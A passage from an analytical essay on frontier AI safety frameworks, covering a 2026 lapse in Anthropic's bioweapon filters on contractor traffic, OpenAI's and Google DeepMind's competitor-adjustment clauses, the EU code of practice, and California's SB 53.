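The report is clearer about when its argument would stop applying. One of its conditions is that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could influence high-stakes decisions. If Anthropic received credible evidence of such use, it would have to reconsider the assessment. Few of the railway or aviation documents state as clearly both an outside condition and the event that would break it. However, Anthropic has limited visibility into how governments use its models, so it might not find out if the condition no longer held.

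By August, Anthropic had reorganised the argument around eight main claims. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) says that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misbehaviour inside the company is "likely to be mitigated". For use outside the company, it calls mitigation only "somewhat likely", though it also considers such harm less likely to arise there.

### A dependency that nobody had listed

The report never mentioned the most important outside safeguard in the February assessment. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

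With the filters off, protection depended heavily on the vendors' checks on the people they hired. Anthropic later concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even attackers in the less sophisticated of its two weapons categories. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

To find out whether anybody had misused the access, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

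That result is reassuring about the past, within the limits of an automated search, but less so about the quality of the February report, which listed the filters as a mitigation in place and did not consider the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and said that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

Neither the strict rule on credit nor the coverage date could have prevented this error. The filters existed, and tests had shown that they worked, but they were not running everywhere the authors assumed. A reviewer who crossed out every third-party mitigation in the February report would have missed the vendors, because the report never mentioned them. It would have worked better to start at the far end of the chain, by logging in as a contractor and asking a question that the filters should block. Someone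 doing this could have found the gap on the first day.

Once Anthropic had found the problem, the policy helped by requiring each Risk Report to disclose noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report. External review might have helped earlier. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request it since April 2026, but had not done so for the August report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

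OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023. Both have also let competitors' behaviour affect their own standards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. A plan to add safeguards after launch would not meet these requirements.

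If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The condition on overall risk is a marginal test, so in the example of companies A and B, someone would have to decide whether going from 20 attacks to 21 is a "meaningful" increase. The requirement to stay more protective is valuable because it stops OpenAI from simply copying the worst competitor.

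In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did the same. The September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, and extends such reviews to some large internal uses. These reviews are a good place to find unsupported claims about outside parties, as external reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case showed when they asked what ordinary oversight could really catch.

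### The European code and California's law

A competitor's carelessness is less of an excuse under government rules. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer should go ahead with a model only if it has judged the most serious risks acceptable.

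That judgement must include a safety margin for uncertainty about how well mitigations work, including the chance that somebody gets around them or that they are deactivated. This is the nearest thing in these frameworks to an explicit discount, and it describes Anthropic's contractor platforms well. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. Under the code, developers should also explain the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold, and a developer that relies on an outside defence could use this explanation to cover what happens if the defence disappears.

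The code lets a developer do less work on a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model must either predate the code or have completed the full risk assessment. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, so a competitor's dangerous model would not qualify even if it were widely used. The developer also needs enough information about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has.

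California's SB 53 mostly leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they apply mitigations and use outside evaluators. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can limit its obligations under the framework by committing to fewer safeguards, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

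Anthropic meets legal requirements like California's through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. Those documents are a better starting point than the policy for finding out which of Anthropic's planned measures California could enforce.

The law is stricter about how developers describe their safeguards. It forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that said a planned filter was already running could break the law even if the filter arrived a month later.

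SB 53 also limits one form of marginal reasoning. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public could get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI that the law regulates. A developer can use this exception if a dangerous recipe is already in a library book, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.
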